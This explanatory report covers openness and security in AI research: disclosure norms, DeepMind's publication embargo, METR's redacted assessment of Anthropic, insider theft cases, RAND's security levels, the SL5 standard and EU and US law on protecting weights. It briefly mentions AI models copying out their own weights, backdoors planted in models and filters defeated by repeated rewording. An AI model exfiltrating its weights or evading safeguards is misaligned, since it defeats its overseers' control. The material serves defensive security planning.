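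The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, one of the leading candidates, after years of public study but before it was in wide use.

Hall and colleagues make a similar case for attack papers, which describe a flaw in an existing system. The flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so withholding the paper protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. Publication pushes the maker to fix it and helps other designers avoid it. Security researchers expect such a paper to offer more than the attack, ideally a fix, and generally expect its authors to warn the maker before publishing.

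Making work open doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers promptly fix any flaws those people find.

### How far the argument applies to AI

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage testing that would reveal flaws, and developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. Hall and colleagues compare this with the early years of computer security, when companies often threatened people who reported bugs. Researchers kept looking for bugs, and the two sides eventually worked out procedures for reporting them.

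Hall and colleagues also want AI developers to write threat models, which state the attacks a system should withstand and those it is not built to stop. A clear threat model might have helped the people who trusted Keras's "safe mode" because of its name.

The argument against obscurity is weaker when an AI system has nothing equivalent to a cryptographic key. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests may be a trained model. Anyone with a copy can try thousands of wordings on their own computer until one gets through, and the developer can't restore the filter's protection by changing a key. The developer can reasonably publish how often the filter fails while keeping the filter private. Hall and colleagues object to obscurity only when it is the main defense.

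Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't apply to trade secrets. It concerns whether a system can withstand attack, so it gives a company no reason to publish a cheaper training method. The case for publishing has to rest on other grounds, such as replication or the public's interest in knowing how fast AI is advancing.

### When defenders can't act on a warning

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that publication favors defenders just because it often does in software. In their analysis, a paper helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it, and helps defenders more if they can use it to find a good fix and get that fix to everyone who needs it.

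A software company can often write one fix and send it to millions of computers. But many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which change much more slowly. If a paper explains how to mass-produce convincing fraudulent letters, no update will make all their recipients harder to fool.

Suppose attackers would take 300 days to discover a software flaw on their own, and the software's maker needs 30 days to fix it.

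- If researchers publish immediately, attackers have 30 days to use the flaw before a fix exists.
- If researchers tell the maker first and publish after 30 days, users who install the fix promptly are safe.
- If researchers tell nobody, attackers can start on day 300 and continue until someone notices and the maker produces a fix.

Suppose a flaw is in an open-weight model, and nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can exploit it immediately if researchers publish, but would otherwise need 300 days to find it, so withholding the research delays attacks by 300 days. That delay shrinks as attackers get better at finding flaws. If AI models let them find this one in ten days, withholding the research delays attacks by only ten.

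A warning can be useful even when there is no fix. In 2013, researchers reported that tiny changes to a picture could make an image-recognition model mislabel it, and for at least a decade no published defense stopped such attacks completely. But the published findings gave potential users a reason not to depend on these models where someone might want to alter images to cause errors. Such a warning is most useful before people rely on the system.

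Neither side of this debate has measured how often publication helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a theoretical framework. Hall and colleagues draw on decades of experience in computer security but acknowledge that much of it is folklore with few written records.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, became famous partly through published work such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the rules made it harder to publish, especially papers that might reveal a product's weaknesses or give competitors a profitable method. DeepMind said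 it was still committed to publishing.

The reported aim was to stop competitors from benefiting, which is a commercial motive. A security motive would be to keep a paper from helping someone attack a system or build something dangerous. The two can overlap, since a paper about a product's weakness may both embarrass the company and help attackers. But a security delay would normally last until a fix was ready, and a standard six-month delay isn't tied to a fix. Six months does make sense for protecting a lead when competitors are only months behind.

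In August 2026, the British company Zeki Data published figures on researchers and engineers leaving DeepMind, using public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about two to one. In 2022–23 it made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

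The timing does not show that the embargo caused the departures. Current and former employees also mentioned rivals' cash offers, poor morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Google had meanwhile moved DeepMind away from open-ended science and toward its Gemini products. That change could have led to both the embargo and the departures.

The leavers' destinations also suggest that freedom to publish was not their main concern. Anthropic, which also keeps much about its training secret, hired a quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026, ahead of Meta with 21% and OpenAI with 14%. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of new arrivals. The embargo on their field might explain the difference, but so might rivals' competition for their skills. A better test would compare researchers whose papers the review delayed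 with similar colleagues whose papers it didn't, but only Google has the records.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic's secrecy has affected outsiders' ability to check how fast AI is advancing. From August to October 2026, the company gave METR confidential data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

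Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

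The remaining public evidence supports the conclusion only loosely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main public analysis used a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures between 1.1 times (almost no change) and 2.9 times. METR's staff had further evidence to help them choose a figure near two, but readers can't assess it.

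*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether AI R&D is likely to keep accelerating. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might disagree with METR in either direction.

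Confidential access did give METR important information that the public lacked. The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a significant speedup from AI, but of less than two times. Brinsa reports that the private version METR read put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

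Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about the company's safety work: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a commercial reason, because laboratories compete on speed, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Since both motives would lead to the same redactions, outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

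In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. Members of Parliament don't compete with Anthropic, so these reasons would justify refusing a confidential copy only if the company feared that they might leak it.

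Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work with Anthropic. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the redactions justified on balance after reading drafts with and without them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where noted.

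Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. This and other earlier reviews dealt mainly with how AI systems might misbehave. A later assessment, in November, asked why Anthropic was improving its models so quickly, and a full answer would include many of the company's trade secrets.

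Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside verification can replace published evidence yet. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so companies don't make standard claims that an evaluator could confirm. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

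### Ways to publish part of a result

Researchers and companies can choose among several arrangements between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What stays private | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review | Usually the employer | The paper, or the passages reviewers object to | On approval or after an embargo; a rejected paper may never appear |
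| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | The researcher who found the flaw, in consultation with the maker | The flaw and how to exploit it | When a fix is out or the deadline passes |
| Delayed detail | The authors | Working code, exact prompts or settings | On an announced date, or when most users have the fix |
| Confidential access | The company, by contract with the evaluator | The evidence, from everyone except the evaluator | Often on no fixed date |

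Pre-publication review is more credible when the reviewers don't benefit from the decision. A laboratory could include an outsider on the review panel and require reviewers to name the harm they expect from publication. It could also publish each delayed paper automatically after a set time unless the panel renewed the delay.

Biologists have found selective withholding hard to arrange. In late 2011, a US government advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials struggled to find a way to share those details only with scientists who needed them, and in 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers.

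Coordinated disclosure, common in software security, starts with a private warning to the maker. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports in the United States, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, adopted a 90-day limit. If the maker fixes the flaw within that time, users get a further 30 days to install the fix. With no deadline, a maker could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it, but a deadline that is too short leaves users exposed. LAION had only a day's notice of the findings about its dataset.

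Warning a system's maker privately and publishing after a deadline works less well when a flaw affects many AI systems. If a prompt gets past the safeguards of a dozen models, the researcher has to send a dozen private warnings, and any recipient could leak the prompt. The maker also needs enough staff to fix the flaw before the deadline. AI can now find flaws in bulk, as Project Glasswing showed, and a volunteer who receives twenty reports at once may be unable to fix every flaw within 90 days.

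With delayed detail, researchers announce a result promptly but hold back the instructions for using it. The announcement can still help capable rivals, like the students who replicated GPT-2, because they learn from it that the method works. Other researchers can't confirm the result without the details, but the authors could let an independent team rerun the experiment in private. They could also publish a checksum of the withheld file, so readers could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

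Confidential access would be easier to accept if the secrecy had an end date. White gave no end date for the redactions and wrote only that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off. Many training methods lose their commercial value as rivals discover them independently or hear about them from former employees. Anthropic could therefore promise to publish much of the evidence after a year or two without losing much commercially. In the meantime, it could give a second evaluator the same data and let them reach their own conclusion before seeing METR's.

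## Protecting weights and methods inside the laboratory

Leaving a training method out of a paper achieves little if an intruder can read about it on the company's internal forum. Many AI companies have, for good reasons, kept the university habit of letting colleagues see one another's work, but this also means one intruder or dishonest employee can collect a great deal of that work.

### Why open discussion helps researchers and thieves

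Suppose a team spends two weeks learning that a change to its training method makes large models unstable. If it posts the result on an internal forum that the whole company can read, a second team planning the same change saves two weeks. Someone on a third team may have seen the problem before and know how to fix it. Failed experiments rarely appear in papers, so the forum may be the only place to learn about them.

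The forum also helps a thief, because it gathers the company's methods in one place, along with the reasons for choosing them and the alternatives that failed. Openness also makes carelessness more damaging. An employee who has read about everybody's work can reveal much more over dinner at a conference than one who knows only her own project, and may not remember which parts are secret.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The hacker had taken no customer data, and the executives believed it was a private individual with no ties to a foreign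 government.

Linwei Ding had access to confidential material as a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company.

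In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, a judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government sanctioned his company and four entities connected with a Chinese investment firm.

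Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." If that is right, a clumsy insider copied files for most of a year despite Google's defenses. An employee working for an intelligence service would probably be harder to catch.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND, an American research organization, has published two scales for judging how well a laboratory protects itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that the defenses would probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) sets out what it would take to protect algorithmic insights, such as new training methods, from each of the same five attackers.

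| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
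| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND says that defenses at each of the first four levels can "likely" stop the class of attacker they are meant for. Of level 5, it says only that one could plausibly claim the defenses would stop most operations by the corresponding attackers. Level 4 is relevant even to a laboratory that no government has made a priority, because the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the size that level is meant to stop.

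The experts Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed widely about the upper security levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

A laboratory can protect its weights and methods at different levels. For example, it might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods if it believes thieves mainly want the weights. Someone who steals weights can run the model immediately, while someone who steals a method still needs computers, data and engineers but can use the method in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years out of date would need about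 eight times as much computing power as its rivals for the same result.

### What changes for a researcher

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person sees only the part needed for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main way to protect methods. In their example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how well another team's cheaper training method works with different kinds of data.

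| Level for methods | How she gets her answer | What an intruder in her account could reach |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole method into a channel that dozens of people can read | The whole method |
| 1 | She logs in and reads the other team's files | Every team's methods |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
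| 3 | An authorized member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | The same, but a pattern of unusual requests would raise an alarm |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her copy | The same, but staff could trace a leaked copy to her |
| 5 | An administrator passes on her request, and two people carry the answer over on a removable drive | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

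At level 2, need-to-know is informal and depends on managers' judgment. Level 3 formalizes it with code names, lists of authorized people and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At level 4, each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who took over every server in one compartment would learn nothing about the methods in another. At level 5, teams in different compartments work in separate, shielded facilities and don't know who is on the other teams.

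The rules also restrict researchers' work and personal lives more at each level. Levels 1 and 2 are largely ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and closing the accounts of people who leave. Level 3 bans personal devices and removable drives for AI research and adds software that monitors employees for unusual behavior. At level 4, researchers can work remotely only from approved locations, and the company reviews their publications, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report certain relationships. They must also take vacations, partly so that whoever covers for them can notice anything odd. Level 5 ends remote work on sensitive methods and may require staff to live at or near the site.

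Even when a summary arrives quickly, it is less useful for research than the full method. It answers the question the researcher asked, but reading the full method might help her notice a problem or a use for it that nobody had thought to ask about.

Compartments must also apply to AI tools. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a protected technique to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. Level 4 therefore bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

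### How RAND built the second scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, while the other ten took part separately. The team also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and how well the proposed defenses would work. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

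The final list has 44 types of attack, 38 of them from the 2024 report. The other six apply especially to knowledge that people can see or talk about, and include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, questioning former employees, and drawing a secret out of a researcher in friendly conversation. The experts considered attacks through people the most serious threat. They also judged that even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, including those that use exposed credentials and badly configured systems.

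The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and on the need for compartmentalization. They disagreed about physical defenses such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these defenses essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

The measures that would slow research were especially controversial. Experts on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would slow research, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the slowdown for a particular organization. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better qualified to judge attacks than how much research a laboratory would lose. The ratings are also opinions, since nobody tested the security levels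 by attacking laboratories that had adopted them.

### Nine days or two milliseconds

A laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold its weights. Suppose a device on the only outgoing connection allows 10 megabits per second. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so the time needed to copy out the weights is:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

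A two-kilobyte description of a training method, about 300 words, takes far less:

16,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 0.0016 seconds, or 1.6 milliseconds

If copying the weights takes nine days, security staff have a reasonable chance of noticing the theft. The thief would also have to use the connection's full capacity the whole time, which would hold up everyone else's work. With a limit of 250 kilobits per second, copying the weights would take about a year.

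No workable limit on connection speed would protect the description. The laboratory would have to slow the connection to one bit every 50 seconds to make sending the description take nine days, and an employee could still memorize it and recite it to someone in about two minutes. If each of Ding's 2,000 pages held two kilobytes of plain text, the 10-megabit connection could transmit them all in about three seconds.

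The limit on outgoing data has to suit the size of the model. At a rate that would take nine days to send out a terabyte of weights, a thief could copy the 56-gigabyte Qwen model in about 12 hours. A thief who could compress the terabyte to a quarter of its size would need just over two days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary controls of this kind.

Compartmentalization suits methods better because it reduces the number of people who can reveal each one. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and ten valuable methods. If everyone knows all ten, a spy can get them all by recruiting one person, but if each method is known only to a separate group of 50, the spy has to recruit someone in every group.

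The same division interferes with research. Five hundred people form 124,750 possible pairs, and only 12,250 of those are within the same group, so about nine pairs in ten could no longer discuss their methods freely. The real loss would be much smaller because most of those pairs would never have talked anyway, but nobody can predict which conversations would have been useful.

Compartmentalizing the weights hinders researchers less, because most of them need only the model's answers, not the file itself. Those answers are text, and even a slow connection can carry a lot of text. A connection of 10 megabits per second can carry the output of about 3,000 AI agents at once if each writes 400 characters a second.

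### The Security Level 5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first detailed plan for reaching level 5, the top of RAND's scale, limits outgoing data in this way. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI laboratories, released version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, specialized chips and staff vetting.

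The laboratory would do its sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Within that network, smaller areas called weight enclaves would hold the protected models. The standard divides the work according to whether it needs direct access to the weights:

- **Inside an enclave:** training and fine-tuning protected models, running them to produce answers, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a model.
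- **Elsewhere on the isolated network:** writing and trying out new code, working with less dangerous models, and running experiments that protected models have designed.

Enclaves would run only code that the laboratory had tested and digitally signed. The standard bans interactive coding inside them, so notebooks like the doctoral student's would have to stay outside. On the rest of the network, researchers could try code before anyone had fully reviewed it, as long as it ran in a confined environment with few permissions.

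Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave, so the limit would still hold if an intruder took over the software or went unnoticed. The standard doesn't set a specific limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. It assumes the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to take out. A laboratory could reduce outgoing data further by summarizing results inside the enclave or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

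This design suits a company whose models mainly do research for its own staff. Serving the public would be much harder, because hundreds of millions of people would need answers from a system with no outside connection. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether laboratories could keep running models for use at level 5.

The enclaves could also hamper training, because each has to fit within one facility and staff would have to make large transfers between them by carrying encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several data centers exchanges data between them constantly, so it might have to stop training across sites or find a very different way to do it. Thiergart and colleagues ask for ideas on this problem and for evidence on whether long-distance connections can be made safe enough.

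Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be banned there. However, the isolated network could extend to secure offices in other cities, so researchers would not all have to move to the data center. The task force doubts that private background checks are thorough enough to catch a foreign state's agents, and suggests that companies may need the government's help.

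Limits on outgoing data don't stop harmful data from coming in. The standard requires laboratories to hold outside data in a separate area and check it for planted examples, but notes that current detection methods can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers.

The standard also protects weights more completely than methods. It counts research and software among the assets to protect, but most researchers would discuss them on the wider network, outside the enclaves. A laboratory worried about losing its methods would need RAND's compartments as well.

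### Which levels laboratories meet

AI companies don't publish their positions on RAND's scales, according to Thiergart. In May 2025, she estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3. She thought a few might have some level 4 measures and that others were much further behind. She based this estimate on her contacts with the companies, and it predates the changes OpenAI made after the July 2026 breach.

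The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that even the best current practice falls short of level 5. The institute hosts the task force, so it has an interest in showing that the work is needed. But the standard supports the claim, because it calls for security features that AI chips don't yet fully provide.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had put into effect the "ASL-3" security standard, which is part of its own scale. It covers criminal groups and many other attackers but excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that specifically target the company. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, including senior researchers, so the matching numbers don't mean the two standards offer the same protection.

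### The dispute over productivity

Even people who want much stronger security disagree about how far to compartmentalize research. Thiergart, who helps lead the task force, said in her 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also considered government clearances too slow and noted that many important researchers are not US citizens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization central to their scale, but they describe what each level would require without recommending that every company adopt the highest one.

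Some engineers who have worked on isolated networks are more optimistic. One, who spent about six years as a developer on such a network in the Israeli military, calls the experience annoying but workable, and says people generally kept the network's secrets because they understood why secrecy mattered. The engineer thinks a laboratory could build a much more comfortable system if it started early. For example, it could let people keep working from home while it tried out a secure office closer to their homes. A laboratory that waited for an emergency would probably just ban working from home.

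AI tools may make working on an isolated network harder than it was for that engineer, because programmers now depend on outside services that the network would cut off. A laboratory could run its own models on the network, but it would need a separate agreement and more computing power for each outside product it wanted to keep, so researchers who had used ten such products might end up with two.

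Safety research could lose more than other work, because much of it involves testing the newest and most capable models, which a laboratory would guard most closely. Interpretability researchers would have to work under the enclave's rules and might not be able to take large amounts of data out for analysis, while researchers in other areas could do more of their work outside. But Thiergart points out that a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards that safety researchers have added. Some critics worry that companies would use the need to protect methods as an excuse to tell the public less.

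No laboratory has published a controlled measurement of how much these rules slow research. The effect can't be measured from experience on military networks, because no similar team did the same work without the restrictions. It can't be measured from OpenAI's delays after the July breach either, because those came from both the new rules and the hurried rebuilding of its systems.

The slowdown probably depends on how long approval takes compared with the work. A researcher with 240 working days a year could run 80 three-day experiments, but only 60 if she had to wait a day for approval of each one and couldn't do anything else in the meantime. The same wait would hardly affect a two-month training run, but it would badly delay a morning of quick tests.

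A laboratory could measure how compartmentalization affects research by randomly assigning similar low-risk projects to open or compartmentalized teams for several months. It could then compare how long the projects took and how good the results were, and count how often two teams unknowingly repeated the same failed experiment. The trial would miss rare but important ideas that come from chance conversations, because a few months might be too short for either group to have one.

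## What laws and codes require of open and closed developers

Laboratories have mostly set their own security rules, but the European Union, California and New York have now passed laws that deal with how the largest developers protect model weights. Such laws are awkward to write because an AI company may guard a model's weights for months and then deliberately put them online. A law can require a hospital to guard patient records indefinitely because the hospital has no good reason to publish them, but the same duty for model weights would make open release illegal. If lawmakers instead exempted every developer who planned to publish, those developers would not have to protect their weights from theft before testing was finished.

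The EU and both states therefore require protection only until release. They differ on how strong the protection must be, when a developer must report a theft, and whether the developer must justify the release.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires developers to document how they made and tested a model, both for those companies and for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Open-source developers are exempt from this paperwork if their license lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Meta's first LLaMA would probably not have qualified for the exemption because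 its license prohibited commercial use.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models, whether open or closed, to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate" or explain what it means for weights that anyone can download.

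These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can comply. CSET describes it as voluntary. Developers may show compliance in other ways, and signing the Code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text.

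Commitment 6 of the Code covers security. A developer must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that might copy out their own weights. This requirement is close to level 3 on RAND's scale, and the Code mentions RAND's report as guidance a developer can measure itself against. The expected measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, limits on the rate of output, background checks and inspection of training data for tampering. A developer may replace most of these with alternatives that achieve the same aim, but must explain why.

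The developer must keep protecting the weights until it either puts them online for anyone to download or securely deletes them. Retiring a model does not end the duty, because a thief could still take the weights from a forgotten backup. The security measures cover only unreleased weights and don't require a developer to sign the published files, which would help users recognize a tampered copy.

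Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code gives no method for deciding which model is less capable, although it sets out tests and a safety margin for a different exemption, which covers models as safe as an earlier one. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether a model qualifies if it is worse at programming than its open competitor but better at biology. The exemption also does not account for sabotage. Someone who breaks in could plant a backdoor in a weaker model before its developer sells or publishes it.

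Before releasing a model, developers who sign the Code must decide whether its risks are acceptable. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. This is difficult for an open model, since anyone with the weights can try to remove its refusals. The Code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard, so a staged release can count in a developer's favor. A developer can still release a powerful model openly, but must justify the decision to the AI Office.

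The justification goes into a report that the AI Office must receive unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The public may get only a summary without sensitive commercial details. If Anthropic's evidence about the pace of its research belonged in such a report, the company could keep it from the public, as it did with METR's findings, but could not withhold it from the regulator as a trade secret.

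### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models. It defines these as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The doctoral student's hospital project would fall far below both thresholds.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff, and the company must follow it.

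The state sets no minimum level of protection. A company that promised little and kept its promise would comply, while one that promised RAND's level 4 and reached only level 3 could face a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise only what they are sure they can deliver. Publishing the plans still has some value because customers, journalists and rivals can compare them and notice a weak one.

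The law treats putting weights online as deployment, just like selling access to a hosted model. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of release, but doesn't need the state's permission. In judging those risks, it may ignore information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous ability merely because a competitor's open model already has it. Under the EU's security exemption, by contrast, a stronger open model relieves other developers of a duty.

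### New York's law before and after amendment

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The first version would have been much stricter on some open releases. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). It also made unauthorized access to weights a reportable incident even if no one was hurt, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

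The amendment, signed in March 2026, replaced the whole text with one much closer to California's. The table compares the three versions, with the last taken from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California | New York, first version | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | At least one frontier model and more than $100 million spent on computing | Same as California |
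| Protecting weights | Publish a plan and follow it | Write a safety protocol and carry it out | Publish a detailed plan and follow it |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Report within 15 days if it causes death or injury | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours if it causes death or injury |
| Risky releases | Publish a summary of the risks | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risks |
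| Status in December 2026 | In force | Replaced | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The state exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

The reporting rules in both states do little to protect weights because of the condition about death or injury. Theft does its damage later, when someone uses the model, and investigators may never connect the harm to the theft. A company that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it under this part of either law. OpenAI's 2023 forum breach wouldn't have required a report either, since the hacker took descriptions of methods and hurt nobody.

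New York's law covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state. Read literally, the law could apply to a Chinese open-weight model running on a computer in Buffalo, though the state would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no American office.

### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government's 2026 measures on frontier models rely mainly on voluntary cooperation. On May 5, it announced that several developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to EY. President Trump's executive order of June 2 then called for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary program for the most powerful models. Developers who join would give the government access 30 days before public release (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Axios' *Trump dodges AI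 rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) confirms that the order doesn't require companies to share information about their models.

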